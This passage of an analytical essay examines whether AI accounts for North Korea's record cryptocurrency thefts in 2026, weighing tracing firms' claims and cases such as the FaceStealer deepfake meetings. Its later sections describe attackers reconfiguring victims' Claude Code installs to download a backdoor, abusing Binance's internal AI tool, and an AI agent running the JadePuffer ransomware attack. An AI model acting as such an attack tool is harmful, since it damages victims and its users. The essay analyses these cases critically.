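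However, North Korea doesn't need much laundering capacity to have an incentive to steal. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne put the Binance theft at around a sixth of the country's estimated gross domestic product. Selling a tenth of the stolen cryptocurrency would bring in more than the entire Bitget theft did, before the brokers took their share. Redbord similarly told Reuters that North Korea needs to cash out only a small part of the haul for the theft to have been worthwhile.

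Selling the stolen cryptocurrency brings it back within reach of the authorities. Jardine thought that investigators might still recover some of the remainder if it entered certain exchanges and their operators froze it quickly enough. The launderers therefore have good reason to wait, and to sell in amounts that brokers can absorb without attracting attention.

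## What do the three firms say AI contributed?

AI can explain the growth in North Korea's thefts only if the hackers' use of it made at least one large theft possible or bigger. Their use of it must also have risen as the losses rose, because a tool that was equally common in 2024 and 2026 can't account for the difference between those years.

It is easiest to show that the hackers used AI, since a faked video or an account with an AI company would be enough evidence. Showing that AI affected a theft is much harder, because that depends on what the same people would have managed without it. Showing that AI use rose requires measuring it in the same way for several years.

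TRM Labs gives AI the most credit of the three firms. Elliptic thinks AI improves an old method, and Chainalysis' explanations for the totals mostly don't involve AI.

### TRM Labs on the largest thefts

In April TRM attributed the Drift and KelpDAO thefts to months of deception and a weakness in how a bridge checked transfers. Its only mention of AI was that its analysts had begun to speculate about it. A month later TRM sounded more confident. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reported TRM's view that the attackers "appear to have used artificial intelligence to select targets and design exploits". Nick Carlsen, a former FBI analyst who now investigates thefts for TRM, said he "highly" suspected that North Koreans had used AI to engineer both thefts. The Star's *AI-hacking threat pushes US$130bil crypto sector to the brink* (2026), a syndicated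 version of the story, quotes his reason: "This is all stuff North Korea never used to do."

The new methods are some evidence that the hackers used AI. The two thefts exploited obscure features of two quite different systems, and a language model can explain an unfamiliar system. But hackers also learn from experience, and if TRM is right that a group other than TraderTraitor robbed Drift, no single team had to master both systems in a few weeks.

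North Korean hackers had also improved sharply the year before, when the Bybit attackers reached a cold wallet through a supplier's laptop, and TRM did not attribute that improvement to AI. Ari Redbord, the firm's head of policy, told a congressional committee in 2025, after the Bybit theft, that North Korea's use of AI was in what TRM calls the "Horizon" phase. TRM Labs' *The Rise of AI-Enabled Crime* defines this as a phase in which uses are mostly theoretical and groups may have AI tools but have not used them at scale. Redbord was not sceptical about AI, and told the committee that computing power would soon limit crime more than human coordination did. If TRM's assessment was right, North Korean hackers could already improve a great deal without much help from AI.

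TRM itself later undercut the argument that the attackers' new methods were a sign of AI. In August, TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) attributed both April thefts to "social engineering rather than novel technical exploits", though it didn't describe whom the attackers deceived at KelpDAO. TRM added that nobody had shown that AI wrote the exploit code behind the year's largest thefts, but it thought AI was "potentially" making it cheaper and easier to infiltrate companies through their staff.

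These statements differ on what AI contributed, though they don't flatly contradict each other, because an investigator can suspect something that nobody has shown. Someone who read only the May coverage would think AI had helped design the attacks. The August report suggests instead that AI may have helped deceive people, though much of the deception at Drift happened face to face.

Carlsen discussed AI again after the Binance theft. EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg story, reports him as saying that TraderTraitor's recent techniques pointed to extensive use of AI. He also described how the group approaches employees with sensitive access, for instance through job offers. Park Seong-su of the security company Zscaler said that AI can reduce the expertise and time an attack requires. That is surely true, but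 it doesn't show that the attackers used AI at Binance. The summary contains no specific evidence from the intrusion, such as recovered code or records of the attackers' AI accounts.

EconoTimes published Carlsen's view on 2 November, the day before Binance released its detailed account. Unless TRM had private information, Carlsen was judging from much less than that account made public. The AI tool mentioned in the account was Binance's own.

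A better circumstantial argument comes from the same Bloomberg story, in which experts estimated that TraderTraitor has only about a dozen members. That is a small group to run a five-month campaign against Binance and then take money from its wallets on ten blockchains, and AI would be an obvious way to handle the work. However, North Korea has thousands of other hackers who could help, and TraderTraitor stole $1.5 billion from Bybit when TRM still considered the country's use of AI mostly theoretical.

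When TRM Labs published its new totals on 30 October, it attributed most of the money to "a few infrastructure compromises". Its key takeaways did not mention AI.

### How TRM scores AI adoption

The index is the nearest thing any of the three firms has offered to a measure of AI use over time. TRM scores four types of crime from 0 to 100 on three components:

- **Prevalence** is the share of known activity that shows some involvement of AI.
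- **Lifecycle breadth** is the number of stages in which criminals use AI, out of targeting, deception, execution, laundering and cashing out.
- **Sophistication** runs from basic AI-written text, through deepfakes, to systems that act on their own.

TRM combines the components into a weighted score and sorts the results into three categories: Horizon (nascent), Emerging (active and growing) and Mature (embedded and scaled). It rates scams Mature and hacking only Emerging. The overall score rose from about 28 in 2024 to 54 in 2026. The Block's *AI adoption in crypto crime rose 40% over the past year* (2026) puts the latest annual increase at 40%, which implies a score of about 39 for 2025.

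For scams, TRM can count victims' reports. It found that the share of reports in which AI was part of the scam had grown about 13-fold since 2022. Reports mentioning AI at all had grown 25-fold, but many of those came from victims who had asked a chatbot about a scam they had already encountered.

Hacking has no comparable supply of victims' reports describing what the attacker used. Where TRM can't measure AI use directly, its specialists assess it, and the hacking score probably depends more on their judgement than the scam score does. If so, the index doesn't independently support Carlsen's suspicion, because both come from the judgement of people at the same firm. The score could also rise as researchers look harder for AI, since TRM counts a capability in a given year only if a dated source shows that it existed by then.

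A score of 54 doesn't mean that AI was responsible for 54% of anything. A few striking cases can raise two of the score's three components, and none of the three measures money.

The hacking category also combines North Korea's thefts with those of anyone else who finds a bug in a blockchain program. TRM recorded 201 hacks in the first half of 2026, up from 83 a year earlier, and attributed the increase partly to AI-assisted bug-hunting. But 4% of the attacks, or about eight, took roughly three-quarters of the money. TRM's evidence therefore better explains why there were more hacks than why North Korea stole more, because North Korea's totals depend on a few very large thefts.

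AI use and losses also did not rise together for most of this period. When TRM published the index on 17 August, the index's score for AI adoption was climbing, but the amount stolen in the first half of the year that TRM attributed to North Korea had fallen by more than 60%. Both had risen after the Binance theft ten weeks later, but this is weak evidence of a link because it depends on one theft.

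North Korea may well have put AI into practice between 2025 and 2026, but the change from Horizon to Emerging doesn't establish this because the two ratings cover different things. The 2025 rating was for "proliferation financing", meaning theft to pay for weapons, and the 2026 rating is for hacking in general. TRM also seems to have relaxed its labels. In the earlier scheme, a crime was Mature only when AI dominated it and needed minimal human input, which would be a high standard even for today's scams. If we take the ratings at face value, they count against AI as the explanation for 2025, because the Bybit theft that made that year a record happened during the Horizon phase.

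### Elliptic and Chainalysis

Elliptic says that the attackers gain access mainly through social engineering, which they refine with AI. This claim is more modest than Carlsen's and easier to believe. Models write fluent English and can adapt a message to each recipient with little effort, so hackers have strong reason to use them.

Even a modest refinement could matter when most attempts fail, but it would be hard to detect. Binance reported that it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts in 2026, and one campaign succeeded. Suppose the hackers made 58 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success. The probability of exactly one success would be 58 × 0.01 × 0.99⁵⁷, or about 33%. If AI had doubled the chance of success to 2%, the probability of exactly one would be about 37%. With these invented numbers, a single success is almost equally likely with or without the doubling.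 Elliptic could therefore be right about AI even if nobody could tell from the record of thefts.

Chainalysis's explanation for the theft totals of the last few years does not depend on AI. The firm attributes them to fake recruiters, North Koreans who get jobs inside cryptocurrency companies, and a shift to fewer, larger attacks.

AI could still have contributed to the thefts indirectly, by helping the planted workers. Microsoft (2026), which tracks these workers across its customers' systems, found them using AI to invent identities, deceive employers and keep their jobs for long periods at low cost. TRM describes workers who use AI to alter stolen photographs and pass video interviews. AI may well have increased the number of North Koreans on company payrolls, but the published accounts of the largest thefts don't involve them.

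### What investigators of break-ins found

Tracing firms mainly study what happens after a theft. Evidence about the hackers' own use of AI is more likely to come from the people who examine victims' computers, seize the attackers' servers or run the AI services.

There is good evidence that North Korean hackers are using AI more, though it doesn't show how much of the stolen money depended on it. Mandiant, the Google-owned security company, reported in February 2026 that a North Korean group had used AI tools to edit images or video for fake meetings. In April, Zerion, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet, lost about $100,000 to an AI-enabled deception. On 29 October, the day of the Binance theft, Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) described the country's hackers as expanding their use of AI, "with varying levels of adoption".

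The biggest documented case emerged on 12 November, when the US Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized the cloud servers behind FaceStealer, a scheme that had taken more than $400 million in cryptocurrency. The FBI said the thefts took place over the previous 18 months. The Justice Department called FaceStealer "Super Intelligence-Enabled", the Trump administration's term for anything that uses AI.

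The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026) describes the scheme. The hackers took over a victim's account and used it to invite that person's contacts to a video meeting. Contacts who joined saw a familiar face because the hackers were playing a real webcam recording of an earlier victim. In other meetings, the hackers used deepfakes of well-known people in the industry. After a few seconds, a fake error message said that nobody could hear the target and offered a fix that installed malware. Meanwhile, the hackers recorded the target's video.

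The genuine recordings make it hard to say what AI added. DiMolfetta (2026), in *FBI disrupts intricate North Korean fake-call scheme tied to $400M in crypto*, emphasised the recordings of trusted contacts, which need no AI and may be more convincing than a synthetic celebrity. The Justice Department said that the deepfakes made the scheme "even more effective". Its investigators may have good grounds for that, but the public figures don't show how much of the $400 million was tied to meetings with deepfakes and how much to meetings with recordings.

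FaceStealer also seems to be the work of a different group, as The Hacker News links it to BlueNoroff, which some researchers call UNC1069, and not to TraderTraitor. Google's most recent findings concern the same group. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) reports that Google found AI-enabled social engineering in several intrusions at cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. The suspected culprits were a group Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, which *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (Bureau of AI, 2026) identifies as UNC1069. Once inside, the hackers changed the settings of victims' copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, so that they downloaded a backdoor.

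In the same update, Google described a more alarming discovery, an exposed server with an AI system set up to look for software flaws and run exploits automatically. EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026) presents it as a separate finding, so it shouldn't count as evidence about North Korea.

| Case | Documented role of AI | Loss |
|---|---|---|
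| Zerion, April 2026 | Helped the attackers deceive the company | about $100,000 |
| FaceStealer, 18 months to November 2026 | Deepfakes in some meetings, genuine recordings in others | over $400m |
| Google's MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE cases, 2026 | Social engineering; victims' coding assistants installed a backdoor | – |
| Binance, October 2026 | Attackers used the exchange's internal AI tool to reach two more computers | $6.36bn |

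FaceStealer took more than the DMM Bitcoin hackers did in 2024, so North Korea could evidently make serious money from a scheme that used AI. Before November, the clearest AI-enabled theft was less than 1/60,000 the size of the one at Binance. The Binance theft was still about 16 times as large as FaceStealer's takings, which were spread over a year and a half. Some of those takings may not be in TRM's $7.4 billion, since TRM leaves phishing out of its hack totals.

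In both the Claude Code intrusions and the Binance theft, the attackers exploited AI that the victim had installed. AI could therefore contribute to larger thefts even if the hackers' own tools stayed the same. This seems at least as promising an explanation as better deepfakes, and Carlsen's published comments don't address it.

### Headlines, sales and silence

Some of the confidence about AI's role comes from headlines. Several called the April thefts "AI-driven", a much stronger claim than TRM made in its April report and stronger even than what Carlsen suspected. EconoTimes ran the headline "AI Helps North Korean Hackers" over an article whose first sentence says AI "may be helping" them.

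TRM's staff also make stronger claims about AI in interviews than the firm makes in its reports. In July the security company Sysdig disclosed JadePuffer, a ransomware attack in which an AI agent did all the technical work after the initial break-in. Redbord told The Block that attacks of this kind were a "civilization-level threat". TRM's index calls such cases early and largely experimental, and notes that the JadePuffer agent left its victim no reliable way to pay.

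TRM has a commercial reason to emphasise criminals' use of AI, because it sells Ardence, an AI investigation platform that it promotes as a way to disrupt AI-enabled crime. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the firm was expanding from tracing cryptocurrency into stopping AI crime, and that its chief executive, Esteban Castano, said banks and law enforcement were eager to get its new tools.

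TRM's interest in selling AI products is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't make TRM wrong. Chainalysis sells AI products too, yet it gives AI a much smaller role in explaining the thefts, so the incentive doesn't determine what a firm will say. TRM's August statement that nobody had shown AI to be behind the exploit code in the largest thefts slightly weakened its own sales pitch, which makes the statement more credible than the interviews.

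The absence of AI from most of the firms' explanations, including Chainalysis', is weak evidence that the hackers did without it. A tracing firm sees coins move between addresses, but not the messages that an engineer received in September or the face on the other end of a video call. It could miss AI entirely even if the hackers had used it every day.

But TRM's Carlsen can't see the video call on the blockchain either. Unless he has unpublished evidence from inside the intrusions, his suspicion is an inference from how sophisticated the thefts looked. The US government does have evidence from inside FaceStealer, and its announcement readily advertised the role of AI there. The announcement also covered the seizure of $1.2 billion from the Binance theft, but its subheading applied the AI label only to FaceStealer. I wouldn't make much of that, since the Binance part was about recovering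 money, not how the hackers got in.
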